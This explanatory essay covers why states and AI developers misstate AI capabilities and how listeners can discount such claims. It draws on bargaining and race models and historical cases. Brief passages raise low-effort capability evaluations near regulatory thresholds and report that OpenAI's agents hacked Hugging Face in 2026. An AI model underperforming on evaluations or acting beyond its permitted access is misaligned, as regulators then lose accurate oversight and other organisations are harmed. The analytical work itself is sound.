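# Why states and developers overstate or understate AI capabilities, and how to discount what they say

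## What a capability claim is and why listeners cannot take it at face value

A capability claim is a statement by a state or an AI developer about what an AI system can or cannot do, or about the resources behind it, such as chips, electricity and staff. Regulators write rules, investors price companies, and rival states arm or negotiate based on such claims. The party making the claim (the speaker) nearly always knows more about the system than the party deciding how far to believe it (the listener). The speaker also often gains when others think it is stronger or weaker than it is. This problem is older than AI. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist. Listeners therefore need to discount a claim, which means correcting it by moving the claimed figure up or down, giving the claim less weight, or both.

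### One claim taken apart

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, published a fairly typical claim in August 2026. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that two versions of the model, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed proteins that bound to 14 out of 15 target proteins. (Many medicines work by binding to a protein in the body, so a new "binder" is an early step towards a drug.) This one claim contains at least five assertions, some better supported than others.

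The claim about what the system did is the best supported, because two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, produced and tested the proteins. But the total of 14 successful targets combines the results of both models. Neither model produced a confirmed binder for maltose-binding protein. Mythos Preview also failed on a target called TNFα, where Opus 4.8 succeeded, so it managed 13 at most on its own.

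Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs bound, depending on the set-up, and the rate ranged from zero to 90% across targets. A target could count as a success with only a few binders. BBF-14, one of the 14, yielded three across all the runs, none of them very strong.

The sessions that took on all the targets together ran for 48 hours and used up to 12,500 hours of computing on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Once they began, humans only approved access requests, kept the infrastructure running and ordered the finished designs. But Claude had first received a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and it did the work by operating existing specialist protein-design programs.

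The weakest part is the comparison with other groups' results. Anthropic compared its results with a "typical" hit rate of 10–15%, which it calculated from a public database. Success varies from 0% to 90% depending on the target, so that average depends heavily on which targets are included. A comparison on one target, RBX1, is better. Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 40%, compared with 3.7% for the entrants in a design competition.

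Anthropic itself published nearly all of this, some of it in footnotes, along with its prompts and data. Many capability claims come with much less information, so listeners have to ask for what is missing or guess.

### Speakers, listeners and private information

Developers are not the only ones who make capability claims. Governments announce national programmes and deny secret ones. Chip sellers make claims about what their hardware can do and what a country could build without it. Intelligence agencies mostly describe other people's systems. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that a state may keep quiet about what it has found because disclosure can expose how it found it. The public may then get the conclusion without the evidence.

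A rival state wants to know what it would face in a conflict, a regulator whether a rule applies, an investor what the company will earn, and a customer whether the product will do the job. These listeners often hear the same claim, so a speaker that wants to look strong to one and weak to another will find it hard to do both.

A speaker has private information, which is whatever it knows about its own systems that the listener cannot observe. A developer, for example, knows about its failed runs, its unreleased models and its costs. This gap would do little harm if speakers could close it by telling listeners what they know, but they can't.

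### Why asking does not settle it

The standard answer comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the fact that fighting is costly, so that before any war there should be some settlement both sides would prefer to it. Yet rational leaders still end up fighting. One of his two main explanations is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. (The other is that states often cannot bind themselves to keep a deal.)

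In his example, two states, A and B, have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split or fight for the whole sum at a cost of $20 each. Each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state. Both are therefore better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30 than they would be going to war.

The example can be extended so that B may have a capability hidden from A. B may be weak, with the same even chance of winning as before, or it may have a hidden capability that raises its chance to 80%. A strong B expects 0.8 × $100 − $20 = $60 from a fight, while A expects 0.2 × $100 − $20 = $0. If A knew whether B was weak or strong, it would offer $31 to a weak B and $61 to a strong B, and they would not fight.

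A learns nothing by asking B whether it is strong or weak, because B will answer "strong" in either case. A weak B gets $61 if it lies and only $31 if it is honest.

A must now choose an offer without knowing whether B is weak or strong. B will accept $61 in either case, which leaves A with $39. If A offers $31, a weak B accepts and A keeps $69, but a strong B goes to war and A gets nothing. Suppose A thinks there is a one in four chance that B is strong. The low offer is then worth 0.75 × $69 = $51.75 to A on average, so A makes it. A quarter of the time this leads to war, when a 61/39 split would have left both sides better off. Once A thinks the chance of a strong B is above about 43%, it switches to the safe offer of $61 and overpays every weak B by $30.

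B could have given the same answer just as easily if it were false. Economists call such a claim cheap talk. In a version of the game where B's secret is its cost of fighting, Fearon proved that unless A picks its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. B can make its claim credible only by doing something a weak B would be unable or unwilling to do, or by dealing with A so often that its reputation becomes worth protecting.

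Listeners discount honest claims too. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the German government took little notice.

A state may also hide its strength when revealing it would help an enemy prepare or would spoil a first strike. Just before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. He was better informed, because Japanese intelligence had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region and Japan's leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their largely untested army. The Russians saw no need to compromise and ended up in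 a war they had not wanted.

*War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Similarly, a motive to mislead about capabilities does not prove that anyone misled. Fearon himself raised a doubt that matters more here. If leaders inferred a rival's strength from its behaviour, diplomatic records should show them lowering their estimates of their own chances of victory when the other side stood firm. He knew of no clear case, although leaders very often revised their view of a rival's *will* to fight. He concluded that bounded rationality, the ordinary limits of human reasoning about complicated things, might explain disagreements about relative power better than secrets do. His argument is therefore a good reason to be suspicious of capability claims, but it does little to show how many of them are false.

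### Lying, selection, silence and error

A speaker lies when it says something it knows is false. Listeners can guard against this by disregarding what the speaker says and looking for evidence it does not control.

Selection is subtler because every sentence may be true. It would have been selection if Anthropic had reported its 14 successes and left out the failure on maltose-binding protein. The listener can accept the reported facts but should ask how many attempts were made, on how many tasks and under how many set-ups. When a speaker stays silent, there is no statement to correct, so the listener has to consider what the speaker would have gained by talking. In a case of honest error, the speaker believes the claim, so motive is a poor guide. The true capability may be higher or lower than claimed, and someone has to repeat the measurement to find out.

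These are hard to tell apart from the outside. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that attack bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences, and that the company said its scientists had given "only high-level direction". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his unpublished work described the same thing, and that he had shared drafts of it with Claude through his private account. He did not accuse Anthropic of taking it deliberately. He suggested that either the work had somehow reached the model in training or, as he thought more plausible, the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement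 implied.

The dispute is therefore about whether the AI worked "on its own", a phrase from the headline of The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre does not dispute that the DNA pattern exists, but his two explanations call for different checks. If his drafts leaked into the training data, Anthropic's scientists may have misdescribed the discovery in good faith, and checking this would require searching that data. If people steered the agents more than the company disclosed, the claim was selective, and the prompts and logs should show it. The two groups may also have reached the same result independently, which happens often enough in science. Anthropic did not answer an emailed request for comment, but that is weak evidence of anything, since a company in a dispute has many reasons to keep quiet. Nobody has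 shown that anyone lied. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement, well before anyone could have resolved these questions.

### Why AI is harder to observe than missiles

Harack and colleagues note that until 1987 states checked every agreement on nuclear weapons unilaterally, by means such as satellite photographs and espionage. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy, and the chips that run it have many other uses. A satellite can therefore show roughly how big a data centre is but not what it computes. A model's performance also depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its best work, and on the harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. In Anthropic's protein trial, Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 26.7% when it handled all its targets in one session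 and 35.1% when each target had its own sessions and more computing. The comparison is inexact because two of the targets were only in the separate sessions. The best version may also be unavailable to outsiders. Anthropic kept protein design out of general access in its model Claude Fable 5, citing the risk of misuse for bioweapons, so anyone who tested only the public product would underestimate what the company's model can do.

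Harack and colleagues say that a state can trivially prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, whereas proving it lacks one is very hard. But the enzyme dispute suggests that a demonstration can show what was produced without showing how much it cost or how much humans helped.

A claim that a model lacks a capability matters most when the developer benefits from the model appearing weak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule under which developers must test new models for how much they would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results look unmanageable, the developer must address the risk before any large-scale release. Such a rule creates a capability threshold, the level at which a law, treaty or company policy imposes extra duties. A developer near the threshold is better off with a low score,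 and a half-hearted effort to elicit the model's capabilities will produce one whether or not anyone intends it.

### What a wrong belief costs

In the bargaining example, A loses $30 when it treats a weak B as strong and $39 when it treats a strong B as weak. Outside the example, the losses are larger, and it is not obvious in advance which mistake will be worse.

A state that overrates a rival may start an unnecessary race. Harack and colleagues warn that an unconstrained AI arms race could consume vast resources, and that fear of a coming shift in power can lead a state to start a preventive war. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the run-up to artificial superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. It attributes that risk more to the difficulty of making binding promises than to hidden capabilities. If that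 is right, better information about a rival's AI would remove only part of the danger.

A state that underrates a rival risks being surprised, as Russia was in 1904, or signing an agreement that restrains only itself. Baker and colleagues say that verifying an AI agreement involves two jobs, confirming that declared computing follows the rules and confirming that no large undeclared computing exists. A government that accepts a rival's assurance that it has declared everything has skipped the second job, and if the assurance is false, the government's restraint gives the rival an advantage. On a smaller scale, an exaggerated test result can lead regulators to impose extra duties on a harmless product, while an understated one can lead them to allow a dangerous model's release without those duties.

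## Working out which way the speaker is pulled

Before checking a capability claim, a listener should work out what the speaker gains if people believe it. This means listing everyone who will hear the claim and what each of them can give the speaker or take away. The listener can then see whether the speaker does better by looking strong or weak.

South Africa's incentive to hide its nuclear programme is easy to identify. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990. Neither superpower wanted it to have the bomb, and discovery could have brought isolation or retaliation. The United States had stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa on suspicion alone, because the country refused international inspections of its reactors.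 South Africa therefore had a strong reason to look weak, and its silence was poor evidence that it had no bomb.

The listener has to repeat this exercise for each claim, because the same government may exaggerate one capability and hide another. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force in the 1950s, hoping to win concessions from the United States. But it hid its biological weapons programme in "closed cities" left off most maps, because it had joined a convention banning such weapons.

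### The motives of states and developers

A state near an AI breakthrough may understate its progress for fear that rivals will attack its programme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that an attack is likely at present: leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not work, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Rendall et al. think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. That side would then have the strongest motive to hide its progress, at the time when its rivals most needed to know about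 it.

Looking strong can attract allies as well as frighten enemies because, as Holmes (2020) notes in *Article Review 145*, people and societies side with likely winners. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may also display a capability to provoke a rival into spending money on defences against something it only partly understands. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the United States used this approach against the Soviet Union.

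Developers have to impress investors and customers, often quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. A developer whose high ranking may last only two months has good reason to promote it early and heavily. That incentive is stronger just before a fundraising round or a share sale, when the price depends on what buyers believe.

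Most of the examples below show a speaker with something to gain, and only a few show a misleading claim.

| Speaker | Motive | Pull | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Deterring rivals or winning concessions | Up | In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages" | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| State | Prestige | Up | In September 2026 President Trump said the United States was "leading China, and all others" | Rendall and colleagues |
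| State | Allies | Up | Soviet designers put missiles, guns and antennae on warships' upper decks, where observers could see them | Holmes |
| State | Investment and talent | Up | China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, an ambition that can attract money and staff | China's State Council |
| State | Making a rival waste money | Up | The United States revealed its B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft late in the Cold War | War on the Rocks |
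| State | Avoiding preventive attack | Down | The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| State | Avoiding export controls or treaty limits | Down | South Africa hid its bombs, and the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| State | Lulling a rival into spending less | Down | President Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress on satellites and did not hurry the American programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
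| Developer | Investors | Up | The Chinese company DeepSeek upset world stock markets with its R1 model in January 2025 | ABC News |
| Developer | Customers | Up | In July 2026 Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max as the most powerful model in its series | ABC News |
| Developer | Recruits | Up | AI researchers strongly prefer to share results openly, so a secretive laboratory may put them off | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
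| Developer | Government contracts | Up | In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, which would need suppliers | Rendall and colleagues |
| Developer | Regulation | Down | Under a rule on weapons-related tests, a low score would spare a developer extra duties | Baker and colleagues |
| Developer | Liability | Down | OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026; after such an incident, proof that a developer knew of the danger may count against it | Rendall and colleagues |
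| Developer | Its own safety commitments | Down | Anthropic withheld protein design from general users of Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| Developer | Copying by competitors | Down | The United States has accused Chinese developers of copying AI models on an industrial scale | ABC News |

Most speakers have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI capabilities, and the strength of those reasons depends on circumstances. A developer has little reason to look weak to avoid regulation if no rule applies to it, and the Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race.

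A speaker may also have reason to overstate one part of a claim and understate another. A Chinese developer wants customers to think its model is excellent. But US-led restrictions are meant to keep the most advanced chips out of China, so the developer may prefer to say little about any such chips it has used. A listener might then discount the performance claim and raise their estimate of the hardware used.

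### Copying as a reason to hide

The copying that American officials complain about is called distillation. The copier sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The copier gains some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the research behind it.

In mid-September 2026, ABC News still reported "industrial-scale distillation" as an American charge against China's developers. The accusers have a motive to make the charge, since copying is a convenient explanation for a rival's progress, and the developers have an equally obvious motive to say they did the work themselves.

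The threat of copying gives a developer a reason to hide its methods and limit who can use its best model, but little reason to understate its test scores. These restrictions also stop outsiders from checking the scores. A developer can say it must keep the details from competitors whether it has a real breakthrough or nothing to show. Secrecy alone is therefore a reason to give the claim less weight, but not to adjust the claimed figure up or down.

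Selling a model also limits how much a developer can hide, because the model has to answer customers' questions and someone who wants to copy it can pose as a customer. The developer can protect the model much better by keeping it inside the company.

### When revealing a secret destroys it

Governments faced a similar choice with military secrets long before AI. The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long studied "clandestine capabilities", which depend on secrecy to work. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a method of tracking submarines may not. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The United States kept the tracking secret because it feared the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the Americans took years to recover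 some of what they had lost.

A capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. If a state announces the capability without proof, the rival will probably not believe it. A demonstration is more convincing but may help the rival find a countermeasure. Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that a long peacetime competition changes this, because a state gains politically from looking strong now and may never fight the war in which the secret would be useful.

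On one account, whether a state should reveal or hide a capability depends on whether the capability is unique and how well the adversary can respond. A state should hide a capability it can't replace if a rival could easily counter it. In the early 1980s, the United States allegedly had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command systems. It kept the programme secret because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

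A state can more safely reveal a capability it could replace, especially if its rival is slow to adapt. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, which exposed Soviet lies about the attack. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

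The theory is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The CANOPY WING story comes from East German intelligence, and the 2020 article relies on one long case study of Cold War antisubmarine warfare. That is enough to show how the trade-off can work, but not how often governments follow it.

Governments can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft worked but apparently fed them misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. The account of the deception comes partly from one of its architects, who had reason to present it as a success.

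Secrecy can also mislead the side that keeps the secret. Holmes objects that a weapon may perform badly if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long describe classified American war games in which many participants had to trust that secret capabilities existed and would work. An official who makes a false claim about a secret programme may not know the truth.

### Applying this to a cyber-capable model

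Suppose a government has an AI model that is unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software, and the model has found one in a rival's power grid. The rival could repair the flaw as soon as it learned of it, so Green and Long's argument suggests hiding it. The model's general ability is safer to reveal, because the rival would still not know which of its systems were vulnerable. The government could prove the ability on its own software or on already repaired flaws.

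Even a general demonstration puts rivals on guard. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of how AI could make it easier to find and "weaponize" security flaws. Showing what their models could do may have won the American developers respect, but it also gave China a reason to strengthen its defences.

If the rival has a similar model, it is unclear whether the speaker gains more by revealing the capability or hiding it. The capability is no longer unique, which favours revealing it. But the rival can also use its own model to find and repair the flaws in its systems, which favours hiding it. Which matters more depends on how quickly the rival can repair them.

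A listener should be suspicious when a government boasts in detail about finding an easily repaired flaw in a rival's systems, because talking about a real one would usually prompt the rival to fix it. The government might still talk if it expected the rival to find the flaw soon anyway. Silence about particular targets means very little, since a government would keep quiet whether it had many targets or none.

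### When better information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race in which knowing the truth about each other often does not make rivals safer.

Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random from zero up to some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.75 has a 25% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a rival's success depends on "enmity". At the maximum enmity of 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

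If two teams have maximum enmity and capabilities drawn from 0 to 2, and each knows only its own capability, each team's best safety level is half its capability. A team at 1.5 therefore chooses 0.75, whatever its rival's capability.

Now suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the weaker team is at 1.4. It gains nothing if the leader succeeds, so it will drop almost every precaution to try to win, which would bring its score close to 1.4. The leader can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety level to 0.1. If the weaker team is at 0.4 instead, the leader can take full precautions, score 0.5 and still win.

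| Capabilities of the two teams | Disaster risk if each knows only its own | Disaster risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 25% | 0% |

The average risk across all possible pairs is 33% when the teams know only their own capabilities and 42% when they know both. It is zero when they know neither, because a team that has no idea whether it is ahead gains too little from cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this last case, since teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

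Public knowledge of capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge. If the enmity is 0.5 and capabilities run only from 0 to 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public. With this narrower range, teams that know only their own capability cut more corners, because differences in skill are smaller and skimping on safety does more to decide the race. When both capabilities are public, a clear leader can see that it doesn't need to cut corners.

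The older model's least realistic assumption is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a race between two states. The state with the higher score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, that state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1 and 73% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows very large, its win becomes certain, as in the older model.

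More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety gives a larger chance of winning. In the main illustration, which has high enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Two states that know they are close gain little by cutting precautions when luck matters a lot, but they may give up most of their precautions when it matters very little.

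Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as research matures. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American government could forecast its progress much better and greatly increased its spending. They therefore favour openness early in a race and secrecy near the end, but they admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, so it is hard to say which advice fits AI now.

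Both models also treat whatever the teams learn as true, so neither directly covers boasts. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race to suggest what a boast can do. In 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four, but the United States believed it was behind and built more than 1,000 by 1965. The researchers think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. This is one case, and it fits their model only loosely because the danger was war more than a technical accident.

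A state that is behind may have another reason to exaggerate. *The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models a bargain in which the leader shares some technology and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind. When the rewards of winning are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The leader has no reason to share technology with a rival that could never catch up. A state far behind that wants such a bargain therefore has a reason to claim it is catching up.

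## When one audience must see strength and another weakness

A government may want one rival to fear its AI systems and another to think them harmless. A developer may want investors to hear about a breakthrough and regulators to miss it. The listener then has to ask which audience mattered more to the speaker, and whether the other's presence made the statement more or less honest.

### Bargaining and reassurance

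Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, distinguishes two situations in which states misrepresent themselves in opposite directions. In coercive bargaining, two states know they want incompatible things, such as the same territory. Each exaggerates how much it wants and how hard it would fight, hoping for a better deal. In reassurance, one state is unsure whether the other is hostile, and the other plays down any opposition so that others don't arm against it. A state can do both at once with the same rival. For example, China might stress its determination over Taiwan while assuring the United States that it accepts the existing economic order.

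One of Yoder's three reasons why reassurance is harder is that power shifts. A weak but rising state has to cooperate whatever its intentions, so its good behaviour today is little evidence of what it will do once it is strong. Its threats are easier to believe, because it will only become more willing to fight as it grows.

Honest reassurance is also risky. A leader who publicly threatens war loses nothing by the threat if he means it, since only a bluffer has to back down and look weak. But a peaceful state that cuts its army to prove its good intentions exposes itself to other enemies. Many peaceful states will therefore avoid such cuts, and a hostile state can pass as one of them.

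The last difficulty is telling what motivates a state's actions. China may want the South China Sea for its natural resources, national identity, regional military power or control of shipping. The United States cares far more about military power and shipping, so a hostile China would say it was acting for resources or national identity. Nazi Germany did this in the 1930s when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. States in open bargaining have less reason to mislead about their motives, because they want concessions on the issues they value most.

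Yoder writes about intentions, meaning what a state wants and how badly. Intentions are separate from capabilities, since a state can be strong and friendly or weak and hostile. Most of his argument seems to extend to capabilities too, though this is an inference. A bargaining state usually gains by looking strong, and a state trying to reassure others usually gains by looking unable to do much harm. An honest claim to be weak goes out of date as the speaker's systems improve. Proving the claim is risky, because the proof would reveal the weakness to every other rival. The owner of a data centre that could train models for cyberattacks can say it is for medical research.

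The part about threats applies poorly to claims about AI capabilities, because a leader can become more willing to fight by promising to, but he can't make an AI model more capable by saying that it is.

### Why a strong state may ask for little

Even in bargaining, a strong state sometimes does better by looking weak. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) models a crisis between a state that knows whether it is strong or weak and a rival that doesn't. The state demands a share of what they are disputing, and the rival either accepts, which ends the crisis, or refuses, which leads to war. If it refuses, the rival decides before the fighting whether to pay for extra forces, which are worth their price only against a strong opponent.

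Suppose the extra forces would raise the rival's chance of winning by 30 percentage points against a strong state and by 5 against a weak one, and that they are worth their price only if they raise it by more than 10 points on average. The rival will then arm if it thinks the chance of facing a strong state is above (10 − 5)/(30 − 5), or 20%.

The rival has to judge a state's strength from the size of its demand. A large demand reveals strength, because a weak state would not risk the war that might follow. The strong state gets a good settlement if the rival gives in, but faces a hard war against a prepared opponent if the rival refuses. A strong state can instead make the modest demand that a weak state would make. It gets less if the rival accepts, but if the rival refuses, it fights an unprepared opponent.

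Slantchev (2008), in slides for *Feigning Weakness*, gave an example from an earlier version of the model, in which neither side was sure of the other's strength. The two sides were bargaining over 100. A strong state could demand 91, which the rival refused 70% of the time, or 45, which it refused 27% of the time. Refusal meant war, which was worth 20 to the strong state after the large demand and 31 after the small one. Both demands were therefore worth about 41 on average, and the strong state made the small one 30% of the time. It could not always make the small demand, because the rival would then have had good reason to suspect modest demands.

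Counterintuitively, the model can give a strong state less reason to feign weakness when surprise is worth more. If the extra forces would add 55 points instead of 30 against a strong state, the rival arms once it sees a 10% chance of facing one. The strong state then has to ask for even less to avoid alarming its rival, so pretending is less attractive. In some of the model's solutions, a strong state always reveals itself. Slantchev therefore shows that feigning weakness can be rational, but he can't tell from the mathematics how common it is.

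His historical example is China's entry into the Korean War. In late September 1950, American leaders were deciding whether to pursue the beaten North Korean army across the 38th parallel. China warned them not to, through state media and through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. It made no visible preparations for war, and the American government concluded that the risk was negligible. In late November, American commanders believed that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They had marched along mountain roads and hidden by day, under orders to stand motionless if an aircraft appeared. Their counter-attack shattered the UN offensive.

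The strategist Thomas Schelling found China's secret entry into the Korean War hard to explain, because entering early and openly might have stopped the UN advance without a battle. Slantchev answers that an open threat might have failed, and the Americans would then have prepared for a Chinese attack and used their air power against it. But he concedes that by the time Mao decided to intervene, perhaps only open Soviet support could have deterred the United States. If so, China had little to gain by showing its strength, and the ordinary value of surprise is enough to explain its secrecy.

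On either reading, the lack of visible preparations was poor evidence that China was weak or unwilling to fight. Slantchev treats the will to fight as part of a state's strength, and he notes that outsiders can usually see an army more easily than the will to use it. AI models are also hard to see from outside, so a government that declines to demonstrate one in a crisis may have nothing to show or may be saving it for later.

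### One public claim, two temptations

A second audience can also make a speaker more honest. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies a speaker who knows which of two things is true and can tell two listeners, each of whom then acts on what she believes. The listeners can believe him only if he does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying, whichever thing is true. When he speaks to both at once, his incentive to lie depends on his total gain or loss across the two.

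Suppose a developer's new model is either strong or weak. A regulator who thinks it is strong will impose duties costing the developer $20 million. Investors who think it is strong will provide funding worth $50 million to the developer if they are right, but only $10 million if they are wrong, because they leave when the product disappoints. The table shows how much the developer gains by telling the truth instead of lying, in millions of dollars. The figures are invented.

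| Who hears the claim | If the model is strong | If the model is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Investors alone | +50 | −10 |
| Regulator alone | −20 | +20 |
| Both together | +30 | +10 |

A developer speaking privately to investors would call its model strong whether or not it was, so they would learn nothing. Speaking privately to the regulator, it would always call the model weak. When it speaks to both in public, it does best by telling the truth whether the model is strong or weak, so both audiences can believe the claim. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

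The public claim is believable only if the duties cost enough to deter a developer with a weak model from boasting, but not so much that a developer with a strong model hides its strength. If the duties cost $60 million, a developer with a strong model loses $10 million by admitting it. If they cost $5 million, a developer with a weak model gains $5 million by boasting. In this example, the duties must cost between $10 million and $50 million. A listener therefore can't assume that opposite motives cancel out just because both exist.

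Farrell and Gibbons mention a similar conflict in company accounts. During the inflation of the 1970s, American firms could have cut their taxes by switching to an accounting method that reported lower profits, yet many were reluctant to do so. A likely reason is that the stock market looked at the same profits as the tax authority. (This was not cheap talk, since a firm's tax bill depended directly on the figure it reported.)

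Private briefings can destroy the effect. A developer might publicly call a weak model strong, then tell the regulator in confidence that the announcement was only marketing. If the regulator accepts this and waives the duties, the developer keeps the investors' $10 million and pays nothing. Investors who know about such briefings have no reason to believe the announcement. The regulator can't rely on the briefing either, because a developer with a strong model would give the same one. The regulator's best defence is to ignore private assurances that contradict the public claim unless they come with hard evidence, meaning material it can check without trusting the developer.

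Privacy sometimes helps, though. A referee may be more candid if the candidate will never read the letter, and a developer might admit a fault to a regulator that it would deny in front of investors. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience alone is also honest with both in public. But McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed for three possible truths instead of two and found cases where private talk was informative and public talk was not. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested such games in a laboratory. Adding a second audience clearly changed how people communicated, and speakers conveyed more information when honesty was possible in theory.

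A speaker may also do best by saying nothing. In another of Farrell and Gibbons's examples, a boss wants to keep both candidates for a promotion. The boss can do so by refusing to say who is ahead, as long as each candidate thinks her chance is good enough to stay for. Telling the truth would make one of them leave. On one account, Saddam Hussein tried to keep two audiences guessing about Iraq's weapons.

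### Iraq between Iran and the inspectors

Iraq used chemical weapons extensively in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. Saddam believed they had stopped Iranian ground offensives and that missile attacks on Tehran had broken Iran's will. He also believed such weapons had deterred the American-led coalition from going further after it freed Kuwait in 1991. These findings come from *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), part of the Iraq Survey Group's Duelfer report. Charles Duelfer led the group, which searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion.

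After the 1991 war, the United Nations required Iraq to disarm under inspection and kept economic sanctions in place. Iraq resisted from the start, giving inspectors minimal access and turning over only the most obvious Scud missiles and chemical weapons, Duelfer recalled in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2010). Iraq destroyed some of the rest without supervision, which made it hard to prove later that they were gone. In 2004 Saddam acknowledged to the FBI that this had been a mistake, according to the National Security Archive's *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (2009).

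Iraq also hid its biological weapons programme. It invented an elaborate cover story for Al Hakam, its main production plant, and for years the inspectors had suspicions they could not confirm. In 1995 Iraq made a partial declaration. Then Saddam's son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled the country, and later that year Iraq admitted that the biological programme had been meant for attack. In 1996 it destroyed the remaining facilities under UN supervision.

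The Survey Group concluded that Iraq lost most of its capability in 1991. Iraq was therefore close to the truth when it later said it had nothing left, but it had lied for four years, so the inspectors had good reason to doubt it.

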